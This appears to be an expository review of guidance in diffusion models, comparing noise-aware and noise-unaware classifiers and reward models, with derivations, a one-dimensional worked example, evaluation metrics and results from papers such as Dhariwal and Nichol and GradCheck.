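# Noise-aware and noise-unaware scorers as guidance signals in diffusion models

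## What does it mean to steer a diffusion model with a scorer?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random pixel values and removing a little noise at each step until a picture is left. Researchers use the same method for video and audio. In a textbook on generative models, Lu (2026) describes diffusion as central to the current state of the art.

A diffusion model trained on unlabelled photographs generates images like those in its training set, but the user can't choose whether it produces a dog or a teapot. One way to steer it is to use a scorer, a second network that rates how well an image fits a target such as the label "corgi" or a written caption. The gradient of that rating gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Adding a multiple of this gradient at each denoising step, which is called guidance,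 moves the image towards a higher score. This is difficult because scorers usually learn from finished photographs, while the image is mostly noise for much of the run.

### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the formulation that the later work on guidance took over. To obtain training material they ruin images on purpose. A clean image $x_0$ goes through $T$ small steps, and step $t$ mixes in Gaussian noise with variance $\beta_t$. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time, because their combined effect has a closed form:

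$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is pure noise, an independent Gaussian random number for each pixel value, and $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$. The signal level $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta_1$ to $1-\beta_t$. It falls from 1, where there is no noise, to about 0. The squares of the two weights always add up to 1, so the noise's weight rises as the image's weight falls. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives 1,000 as the typical number of steps.

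Ho and colleagues increase $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, which makes $\bar\alpha_t$ about 0.08 at step 500. The image then has weight 0.28 and the noise 0.96, so noise outweighs the image by more than three to one halfway through the process. A scorer that guides sampling from the start has to work on images even noisier than this for the first half of the run.

The denoiser, written $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, learns to remove noise. In each training iteration, we pick an image, a step number and some noise at random, mix them by the formula, and feed the mixture and the step number to the network. We then adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise we added.

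Generation then runs the other way. The sampler draws $x_T$ as pure noise and, for each $t$ from $T$ down to 1, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The first term is the step's mean, $\mu$. The sampler computes it by subtracting a small fraction of the predicted noise (about a hundredth at step 500) from the current image and slightly rescaling the result. The second term adds fresh Gaussian noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, except at the last step. Each step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$.

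The denoiser's output also allows a jump straight to the end. Put the predicted noise in place of the true noise in the noising formula, solve for the clean image, and the result is the predicted clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The mean of Ho and colleagues' sampling step is already a weighted blend of $\hat x_0$ and $x_t$. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting an average, so an ideal denoiser's $\hat x_0$ is the average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$, each weighted by its probability given $x_t$. A later section discusses how this average can mislead a scorer.

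### The guidance update

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, worked out what a scorer should add to the sampling step. Suppose the sampler is to draw the next image given both the current one and a target class $y$. Probability theory requires it to weight every candidate for the next image by the probability that a classifier assigns to $y$ for that candidate. There is no easy way to sample from the product exactly. When the steps are small, however, the classifier's log-probability is close to a straight line across the narrow range of candidates, and a Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a straight line is the same Gaussian moved sideways. The sampler can then draw

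$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance of the ordinary step, and $p(y\mid x_t)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target $y$ given the noisy intermediate $x_t$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$ is the direction in pixel space that increases the log of this probability fastest. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ scales the gradient by the step's variance, so guidance changes the image a lot early on, when much of it is still undetermined, and very little near the end.

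The guidance scale $s$ multiplies the whole push. The derivation gives $s=1$, but Dhariwal and Nichol needed larger values in practice. They justify these by showing that multiplying the gradient by $s$ amounts to guiding with a classifier proportional to $p(y\mid x)^s$. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 sharpens the distribution, so samples concentrate on the images the classifier is most confident about. This tends to make each sample better and the set less varied. Some samplers add no fresh noise, so $\Sigma$ is zero and the push would vanish. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol instead subtract $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$ from the predicted noise.

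A classifier covers only the labels in its training set. For free text, the usual scorer is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP uses an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ to turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how well any image fits any sentence. During training, a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 for CLIP) gives $N\times N$ combinations of image and text, and the objective raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the rest. CLIP guidance replaces the classifier's log-probability with the dot product $f(x_t)\cdot g(c)$ for a caption $c$. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues did this in *GLIDE* (2021) with a CLIP model they had trained on noisy images.

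Classifier-free guidance needs no separate scorer. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single denoiser to work both with and without the label, by swapping the label for an empty one in a random share of the training examples. At each sampling step the denoiser runs twice, and the sampler combines the two predictions. In the notation of Nichol and colleagues, where $\varnothing$ is the empty caption,

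$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing) + s\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

Setting $s=1$ gives the ordinary prediction for the caption, and a larger $s$ goes further in the same direction. (Ho and Salimans write $w$ for $s-1$.) If both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of an implicit classifier obtained by Bayes' rule, $p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$. They are not exact, and Ho and Salimans point out that the difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Because the denoiser is trained on noisy images, classifier-free guidance avoids the problem of a scorer trained only on clean images, which makes it a useful baseline for methods that do use a scorer.

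### Noise-aware scorers, and how a gradient can fail

The guidance update uses a score of $x_t$, a noisy image. A noise-aware scorer is trained on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images, and it usually takes the step number as a second input. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifiers on such images. A noise-unaware scorer, such as an ordinary image classifier or the public CLIP, is trained only on clean images. Ho and Salimans list several drawbacks of classifier guidance, including that one generally cannot plug in an existing classifier.

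Papers also distinguish robust from non-robust classifiers, but they use "robust" in two senses. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a classifier trained on noisy images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses it for a classifier that is trained adversarially, on images deliberately altered to fool it, and that also takes the diffusion step as an input.

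Bad guidance can come from an uninformative gradient or an adversarial one, and the two may need different remedies. An uninformative gradient points in a nearly random direction, so following it improves neither the score nor the quality and has about the same effect as adding a little noise. Vaeth and colleagues check for this by measuring the cosine similarity between the guidance terms at consecutive steps. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity near zero suggests that the scorer's gradient does not point in a consistent direction.

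An adversarial gradient raises the score by changing the picture in ways that affect the scorer's output without bringing the picture closer to what the score is meant to measure. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but a classifier mislabels them. The steadiness check of Vaeth and colleagues would not reliably detect such a gradient, because a misleading direction can be as constant as a good one.

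Researchers disagree about how much of ordinary guidance is adversarial. Ho and Salimans observe that classifier-guided sampling has the same form as a gradient-based attack on the classifier, because each step changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the guidance scale by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples, but their classifier was noise-aware, so the finding may not hold for a noise-unaware one. The 2022 work on robust classifiers suggests that even noise-aware training leaves room for improvement. Adversarially robust classifiers tend to have "perceptually aligned gradients", meaning that following them changes an image in ways a person would also see as moving it towards the class. In paired comparisons with the same label and random seed, human raters markedly preferred samples guided by such a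 classifier to those from Dhariwal and Nichol's method.

### Yardsticks

The most common measure of generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the labelled photo collection ImageNet, and the activations of its last pooling layer serve as a description of each image. The method treats each set of descriptions as a Gaussian, with means $m$ and $m_w$ and covariance matrices $C$ and $C_w$ for generated and real images, and computes

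$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m-m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. The first term measures the difference in typical content, and the second measures the difference in spread, so a model that repeatedly generates one flawless dog still gets a poor FID. The measure needs many images, and the 2017 paper generated 50,000 for each evaluation. FID also depends on the size of the real set. When Nichol and colleagues removed the 21% of their reference images that resembled training data, FID rose from 12.24 to 12.89, and they attributed most of the rise to the smaller set.

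Class-conditional FID compares generated images of one class with real images of that class, so it is sensitive to whether guidance produced the intended class. It also leaves fewer images for each comparison. Vaeth and colleagues used 64 generated images and 64 real ones, which is too few to reliably estimate the covariance of the Inception layer's 2,048 outputs, so only large differences between their FID values are likely to be meaningful.

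Ho and Salimans raise a deeper concern about FID, which is computed with Inception, itself an ImageNet classifier. Gradients from another ImageNet classifier might improve FID by fooling Inception rather than by improving the images. Their experiments reached a similar trade-off between quality and variety without classifier gradients, which shows that a good FID does not require fooling a classifier. Classifier guidance may still get some of its FID that way.

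Human preference judgments avoid this problem but cost more to collect. Nichol and colleagues showed raters two images and asked which was more photorealistic or, separately, which better matched the caption. They collected 1,000 comparisons per question for their main results and counted a tie as half a win for each model. They then converted the wins into Elo scores, as used in chess, where only the differences between scores matter. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%.

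The easiest measure to compute is the guiding classifier's own accuracy, the share of finished images that it assigns to the target class. Vaeth and colleagues report it alongside FID. If it is low, guidance failed at its own objective, probably because the gradient was uninformative. A high value is not evidence of image quality, because the sampler works to raise this number throughout the run, and an adversarial gradient raises it as readily as a useful one.

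Dhariwal and Nichol saw this happen when they guided a diffusion model trained without labels. At scale 1, their classifier gave the intended ImageNet classes a probability of around 50% on the final samples, which is high for 1,000 classes, but the samples did not look like those classes. FID was 33.0, worse than the 26.2 of the same model without guidance. At scale 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100%, the images matched their classes, and FID fell to 12.0. Guidance raised the classifier's probabilities at both scales, so it took inspection and FID to tell the failure from the success. A scorer closely related to the guiding one can also be unreliable for evaluation. Nichol and colleagues found that CLIP guidance produced higher CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance, but human raters preferred the classifier-free images, even though the scores came from a different CLIP model than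 the one that supplied the gradients.

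## Which gradient should a scorer supply on a noisy image, and how is it trained to supply it?

The guidance update needs the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$. The meaning of $p(y\mid x_t)$ is clear enough for a finished photograph, but it has to be defined for an image that is mostly noise, and that definition also determines how to train the scorer.

### The correct gradient

A sampler that should produce only class $y$ needs, at each noise level, the gradient of $\log p(x_t\mid y)$, the log-density of noisy images whose clean originals belong to $y$. Bayes' rule splits this gradient in two:

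$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

A further term, $-\log p(y)$, drops out because it doesn't depend on $x_t$. The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right, which equals the predicted noise divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. (Papers call this term "the score", which is unrelated to the rating a scorer outputs.) The scorer has to supply the second term for the noisy image at that noise level, or the equation doesn't hold.

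Dhariwal and Nichol prove the matching result for a sampler that moves in discrete steps. Their proof uses the fact that the noising process does not depend on the label. Once we know $x_t$, the noisier image $x_{t+1}$ from the sampler's previous step therefore gives no further information about the label, so the sampler can weight each candidate for $x_t$ by $p(y\mid x_t)$ alone.

The same fact gives a formula for the probability itself:

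$$p(y\mid x_t) = \int p(y\mid x_0)\,p(x_0\mid x_t)\,dx_0 = \mathbb E\big[p(y\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

In words, we average the probability of class $y$ over every clean image that could lie behind $x_t$, weighting each image by how likely it is to be the original. With little noise, these images are nearly identical, so the average agrees with an ordinary classifier. Close to pure noise, any image in the dataset could lie behind $x_t$, so the average is about the share of class $y$ in the data, whatever $x_t$ looks like. Its gradient is then close to zero, so a correct scorer provides almost no guidance at the start of sampling.

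Many scorers output a rating instead of a class probability, for example how attractive people would find a picture. Call the rating of a clean image $r(x_0)$. The usual way to favour high ratings is to multiply the probability of each clean image by $e^{r(x_0)}$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. If we then add noise to images from this reweighted collection, their density at step $t$ is proportional to $p(x_t)\,\mathbb E[e^{r(x_0)}\mid x_t]$, so the scorer should supply

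$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

Setting $r(x_0)=\log p(y\mid x_0)$ gives back the classifier formula. This target differs from the average rating $\mathbb E[r(x_0)\mid x_t]$. For example, if $x_t$ is equally likely to have come from a clean picture rated $+4$ or one rated $-4$, the average rating is 0, but the target, the log of the average of $e^r$, is about 3.3. The reweighted collection favours the good picture over the bad one by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, so guidance should steer sampling toward noisy images that could have come from a very good picture, even if a very bad one is just as likely. When the ratings of the possible clean pictures differ only a little, the target exceeds the average by about half their variance, and the choice hardly matters.

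Dhariwal and Nichol justify a guidance scale $s>1$ by the sharpened classifier $p(y\mid x)^s$, which is valid at each noise level separately, but the sharpened distributions at different noise levels are generally not noised versions of one clean distribution. For example, if every clean image in a dataset belongs to exactly one class, $p(y\mid x_0)$ is 0 or 1 and raising it to a power changes nothing, so the correct gradient for every $s$ is the one at $s=1$. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't justify large scales, and the case for them rests on the images they produce.

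### A worked case in one dimension

In one dimension, we can calculate the correct gradient by hand and compare it with the gradient of a classifier built only for clean data. Each "image" is a single number. The two classes are equally common, and both are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The + class is centred at $+1$ and the − class at $-1$, so the clean classes barely overlap.

At a signal level of $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the noising formula gives $x_t = 0.1\,x_0 + 0.995\,\varepsilon$. The centres move to $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and each class now has variance $0.01\times0.01+0.99=0.9901$. The two classes overlap almost completely. The log-odds of + against −, which we get by dividing one Gaussian density by the other and taking the logarithm, are

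$$\frac{2\times 0.1\times x_t}{0.9901} = 0.202\,x_t$$

At $x_t=-0.5$ the log-odds of the + class are $-0.101$, so its probability is 0.475. The gradient of the log-probability is the slope of the log-odds times the probability of the other class, $0.202\times0.525=0.106$. The point is only slightly more likely to come from the − class, and the correct push towards + is gentle.

A perfect classifier for the clean data has log-odds of $200x$, by the same calculation with centres $\pm1$ and variance 0.01. If we give it $x_t=-0.5$ as though it were clean, its probability for the + class is about $4\times10^{-44}$ and its gradient is 200, nearly 1,900 times the correct value. At $x_t=+0.5$ its gradient is practically 0, where the correct value is 0.096. Its outputs are wrong at both points only because $x_t$ is noisy.

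In Ho and colleagues' schedule, a signal level of 0.01 falls near step 674, where the step variance is about 0.0135. At guidance scale 1, the correct gradient moves the sample by about 0.0014, far less than that step's random noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.116. The clean-data classifier's gradient moves it by 2.7, from $-0.5$ to about $+2.2$, where that gradient vanishes even though the correct probability of the + class is only about 0.61.

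The correct gradient also depends strongly on the noise level, as the same calculation for other signal levels shows.

| Signal level $\bar\alpha_t$ | Slope of the correct log-odds | Probability of + at $x_t=-0.5$ | Correct gradient at $x_t=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.202 | 0.475 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 0.198 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 17.4 | 0.00017 | 17.4 |
| 1 (clean) | 200 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 200 |

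For the same input, $-0.5$, the correct gradient can be 0.1 or 200 depending on the noise level, so a noise-aware scorer usually takes the step number as an input too. A network that reads a whole image could estimate the noise level from the graininess of the pixels, but it can't do this from a single number.

The example also shows how much the two targets for a rating can differ. Suppose the rating is $r(x_0)=\log p(+\mid x_0)$, which is about 0 for clean examples of the + class and about $-200$ for those of the − class. At a signal level of 0.01 and $x_t=-0.5$, the average of $r$ is about $-105$, and the gradient of that average is about 10, almost a hundred times the correct 0.106. Even a scorer that learned the average rating perfectly from correctly noised data would therefore supply a gradient that is far too large.

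### Training on noised images

Nobody has to compute the average over clean images. An ordinary classification loss finds it if the training images carry the right noise:

1. Draw a clean image $x_0$ with its label $y$, then draw $t$ and the noise and compute $x_t$, as in the denoiser's training.
2. Give $x_t$ and $t$ to the classifier, which returns a probability $q(\cdot\mid x_t,t)$ for every class.
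3. Adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss $-\log q(y\mid x_t,t)$, and start again.

To see where this leads, imagine that many training draws land on exactly the same $x_t$ at the same step. They come from different clean images, so their labels differ, and each label turns up with frequency $p(y\mid x_t)$. The average loss at this point is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x_t)\log q(y\mid x_t,t)$$

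This sum equals the entropy of $p(\cdot\mid x_t)$, which the classifier can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when $q(y\mid x_t,t)=p(y\mid x_t)$. Even the best classifier has a high loss on very noisy images, because they contain little information about the class.

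In practice no two draws produce the same noisy image, so the network has to generalise from nearby ones. The loss also depends on the classifier's probabilities, while guidance uses their slope. A classifier whose probabilities have a small, rapid ripple has nearly the same loss as a smooth one, but its gradient can point in a very different direction. So although the classifier would converge to the right probabilities with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this tells us less about the gradient of a real classifier. The improvement from adversarial training in the 2022 work on robust classifiers fits this explanation, since that training penalises abrupt changes in the output.

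### Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol credit two earlier groups with the idea of guiding a diffusion model with a classifier. Their contribution was to make it work on a large scale. They took the half of the denoiser's architecture that shrinks the image into a compact description, and added a pooling layer and an output for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifiers have between 43 and 65 million weights, compared with 422 million for the denoiser at 128×128 pixels. They trained the classifiers for 300,000 iterations at the lower resolutions and 500,000 at the higher ones, using random crops to reduce overfitting.

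Their best results came from guiding a denoiser that already takes the class label as an input. BigGAN-deep, in the last column, is a generative adversarial network and was the strongest competitor at the time. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

| ImageNet resolution | Guidance scale | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Recall without and with guidance | FID of BigGAN-deep |
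|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 0.5 | 5.91 | 2.97 | 0.65, 0.59 | 6.02 |
| 256×256 | 1.0 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.63, 0.52 | 6.95 |
| 512×512 | 4.0 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 0.60, 0.42 | 8.43 |

Guidance cut FID by half or more at every resolution, but it also reduced variety. A larger scale trades away more variety for realism. At 256×256 and scale 10, individual images scored as more realistic, but recall dropped to 0.32 and FID rose again to 9.11. Guidance also allowed much shorter runs, and the guided model at 256×256 still reached an FID of 5.44 with 25 sampling steps instead of 250.

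These gains are weaker evidence for the Bayes target than they seem, because a denoiser that takes the label as an input already models $p(x_t\mid y)$, which is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)$. Adding the classifier's gradient at scale 1 counts the label a second time. If both networks were perfect, the correct guidance scale would be 0. So the table shows that sharpening with a noise-aware classifier improves FID, but it gives little evidence of how close the classifier's gradient is to the correct one.

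The model without labels is the better test because scale 1 is theoretically correct for it, and guidance at that scale failed. An exact denoiser and an exact classifier would have produced samples that followed the class distributions, so at least one of the two networks was substantially inaccurate. Dhariwal and Nichol did not separate the two sources of error.

### How much a noisy image reveals

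The task is difficult partly because a very noisy image contains little information about its class. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added noise to labelled photographs, ran them through a diffusion model's denoiser, and trained linear classifiers to predict the class from the denoiser's internal activations. These classifiers did little better than chance at high noise but exceeded 80% accuracy near the end of denoising. A linear classifier can miss information that a larger network would find, but the pattern matches the one-dimensional case, where the correct gradient is tiny until little noise remains.

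When Wang and colleagues instead recorded the activations during generation and used the class of the finished image as the label, the activations predicted the class even at high noise. This is compatible with the earlier result because their sampler adds no fresh noise. It always turns a given $x_t$ into the same image, so the outcome is already fixed even when many clean photographs could have been noised to give $x_t$. The Bayes formula requires the average over those photographs, whereas a scorer trained on the sampler's own runs would predict which image this sampler will make.

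In the same study, guidance with a noise-trained classifier put 86.0% of the samples in the target class, with an FID of 41.9. Wang and colleagues' method uses no gradients during sampling. It shifts the early steps with class statistics and later adds a fixed direction to the denoiser's activations. It put 96.6% of the samples in the target class, with an FID of 41.4.

Classifiers trained on noisy inputs have also worked poorly outside image generation. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that generate a whole sequence of actions by diffusion and must keep its total cost, such as the amount of unsafe behaviour, under a limit. Earlier planners of this kind used a classifier to predict the cost from the noisy sequence, but the paper reports that these predictions correlated weakly and unstably with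 the true cost across several tasks. Some of this is unavoidable, since even an ideal predictor can't determine the final cost from a sequence that is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues instead gave the cost limit to the denoiser through classifier-free guidance and used a separate predictor's gradient only for the reward. The resulting planner met the limit on 36 of 38 tasks.

### The price

A noise-aware scorer needs its own training run. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) reports that this takes more than 200 GPU hours for ImageNet at 128×128. Dhariwal and Nichol report a similar figure of 9 days (216 hours) on one V100 GPU, and 46 days at 256×256. They still call the classifier lightweight, because the diffusion model took 521 V100-days at 128×128 and 916 at 256×256.

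When Dhariwal and Nichol cut the training of their noise-aware 256×256 classifier from 500,000 to 150,000 iterations, the compute fell from 46 to 14 V100-days, and the FID of the guided samples rose only from 6.49 to 6.68. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024), training a classifier on noisy images took 8 hours on a single GPU at 64×64 and 13 hours at 128×128.

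Whoever trained the diffusion model can easily afford to train a noise-aware scorer too. For someone who downloads a finished model and wants to steer it towards a new goal, the scorer may be the whole expense, and the data may be unavailable. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) call noise-aware training effective but often infeasible, because of the computing cost and because some data, such as medical images, is hard to obtain. They add that very few noise-aware models are public. A classifier also needs labels, and Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledge that their method is limited to labelled datasets.

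A noise-aware scorer is also tied to the diffusion model it was made for. If only the noise schedule changes, the scorer can still be used, because the distribution of $x_t$ depends on the step only through the signal level. The user can find the step of the old schedule that has the same signal level and pass that step number to the scorer. A change in the representation the diffusion model works on is more serious. Most large image generators now run on latents, compressed codes that a separate network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) computes from images and turns back into pixels. Two models with different VAEs represent the same picture by different numbers, so a scorer made for one won't work on the other's latents.

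### Noise-aware reward models since 2025

Much of the recent work on noise-aware scorers concerns reward models, which learn to predict which of two images people prefer. Researchers mostly use them to fine-tune the generator to make preferred images by itself, and less often to steer individual samples. Several of these methods compare candidates partway through denoising, so they still need ratings of noisy images.

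*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) builds its reward model from a diffusion model, whose denoiser has already learned to extract features from noisy latents at every step. The Latent Reward Model (LRM) uses features from the denoiser and text encoder to score how well a noisy latent fits a prompt. The researchers train it on pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between images. They encode both images as latents, add noise of the same strength, and train the model to score the preferred one higher. The loss is $-\log\sigma(S_w-S_l)$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the scores of the noisy winner and loser and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

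This loss assumes that noise leaves the preference unchanged, which is often false. A picture may win for its fine detail even though it fits the prompt worse, and noise destroys fine detail first. In nearly half of the Pick-a-Pic pairs the winner has the lower aesthetic score, and in about 40% it has the lower CLIP score. The team therefore kept only the pairs in which the winner matches the text better and does not look much worse, about 169,000 of 512,000.

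The most relevant comparison for noise-awareness is with the step-aware preference model (SPM; Liang et al., 2024). SPM takes the step number as an input, along with a decoded picture of the predicted clean image instead of the noisy latent. That picture is blurry at high noise, so SPM leaves out the noisiest quarter of the steps. The researchers fine-tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, with each reward model. They judged the results by PickScore, a CLIP-based model of human preference, and GenEval, which checks whether the image contains the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt.

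| Generator | Reward model | PickScore | GenEval | Training time (A100 GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | none | 20.56 | 42.56 | – |
| SD1.5 | SPM | 21.22 | 40.46 | 80 |
| SD1.5 | LRM | 21.69 | 48.39 | 23 |
| SDXL | none | 21.65 | 49.40 | – |
| SDXL | SPM | 22.70 | 50.52 | 234 |
| SDXL | LRM | 22.86 | 59.27 | 92 |

GenEval is the more independent measure, since PickScore was trained on the same collection of choices as LRM. The two methods also differ in more than the reward model, including how they filter the data and choose training pairs. With SD1.5, LRM training on only the noisiest steps, from 750 to 950, reached a GenEval score of 48.28, almost the full LRM result. Training on only steps 0 to 700, roughly SPM's range, reached 44.93, and its PickScore of 21.02 was below SPM's. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the heavily noised steps.

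The LRM results also show that such a scorer depends closely on its latent space. The version built on SD1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same VAE, from 48.59 to 56.01. It lowered the score of SDXL, which uses a different VAE, from 49.40 to 40.85.

LRM predicts human preferences with modest accuracy. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four sets of human comparisons, and it picked the preferred image about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own model, DiNa-LRM, which uses a newer diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and about 800,000 comparisons, reached 71.5%. HPSv3, which builds on a large vision-language model and reads clean pixels, reached 74.8%. These scores are for finished images, so they don't directly measure accuracy on noisy ones.

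The loss of DiNa-LRM accounts for the uncertainty that noise adds to preferences. The model turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability by dividing it by a spread that grows with the noise. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, a score difference of 0.2 means a 92% preference between clean images, but only about 54% when both are pure noise. A fixed spread would force the network to shrink its scores as the noise rises. The growing spread raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%, and from 70.4% to 72.5% when the model combined readings at three noise levels. Anyone who used the raw score for guidance would have to divide it by the spread, because that division accounts for much of the weakening that the correct gradient requires.

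Liu and colleagues also trained versions on a single noise level. The version trained only on clean latents reached 64.9% on average, against 70.7% for one trained on all noise levels with the same fixed spread. The two were nearly equal on the test set from the same source as the training data, at 74.4% and 75.1%, so the gain was in generalising to other data. The comparison may favour the noise-trained version, because the default test first adds noise to the image, which would put a model trained only on clean latents at a disadvantage. The noise level in that test is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on finished images was best when the model was given them at noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7.

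None of these preference losses trains the scorer to estimate $\log\mathbb E[e^r\mid x_t]$. For example, the noisy image from before is equally likely to come from a picture rated $+4$ or one rated $-4$. If it is compared with a noisy image whose original certainly has rating 0, people would prefer the first image's original half the time, so a model trained on pairs gives both noisy images the same score. The exact guidance target is 3.3 higher for the first. This difference may be harmless for fine-tuning, which only requires knowing which candidate is better. For sampling from the reweighted collection it is an error, which is largest at high noise, where the possible originals differ most.

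Researchers have built several more noise-aware reward models for video, partly because decoding a whole video at every step takes a lot of compute. They differ in what they learn to predict. *Euphonium* (2026) steers sampling with the gradient of its reward model, so it is the closest of them to classifier guidance. The model takes a noisy video latent, the step and the prompt, is initialized from some of the layers of a pretrained video denoiser, and is trained on pairs with the same noise added to both members. *LatSearch* (2026) uses its model to search among partly denoised candidates. It labels each earlier latent with the finished video's rating, scaled by the latent's similarity to the final one. This rule of thumb has no Bayes derivation, and it can give different labels to two latents at the same step whose finished videos received the same rating.

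*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) treats denoising as a sequence of decisions and trains a critic that estimates, from a noisy latent, the expected rating of the final image. This is the right quantity to estimate here because the fine-tuning aims to maximise the expected rating. But it is also the average of $r$, which gave a gradient almost a hundred times too large in the one-dimensional example, so adding the critic's gradient to an ordinary sampler would not correctly draw from the reweighted collection.

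A scorer that works on latents is not necessarily noise-aware. The image and video reward models in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) take only the final, fully denoised latent as input, so noisy intermediate latents would fall outside their training data, as they do for the clean-data classifier. The reward model in *CoRe* (2026) instead compares generated and real video latents at the same noise level, and it continues to train alongside the generator.

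## What happens when a scorer trained on clean images reads noisy ones?

In the one-dimensional example, a classifier built for clean data gave a gradient of the wrong size on a noisy input. An image classifier is far more complicated and could fail in other ways. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues studied this with two classifiers that differ only in their training images.

### Two classifiers and four balls

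Photographs in collections such as ImageNet often contain several objects or fall between classes, which makes it hard to tell whether guidance worked. Vaeth and colleagues therefore made a data set called SportBalls. Each image is 64×64 pixels and shows one of four sports balls on a white background, at a random position, size and angle. The balls are alike in shape but differ in colour and pattern. A diffusion model with 22.5 million weights learned to generate these images without labels, which took almost three days on one GPU. It uses Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, with 1,000 steps.

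Both classifiers use the same small MobileNet architecture, with 1.5 million weights, and the same training script. The noise-unaware one trained for about 2 minutes on clean images, and the noise-aware one trained for about 16 minutes on images noised to a random step of the schedule. Since the architecture is the same, the noise-aware classifier apparently has no input for the step number and has to infer the noise level from the pixels.

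Both classifiers label more than 99% of clean images correctly. On noisy images drawn from all diffusion steps, the noise-aware classifier reaches 64.1% accuracy and the noise-unaware one reaches 26.65%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Vaeth and colleagues consider 64.1% good because the noisiest third of the images has no visible structure.

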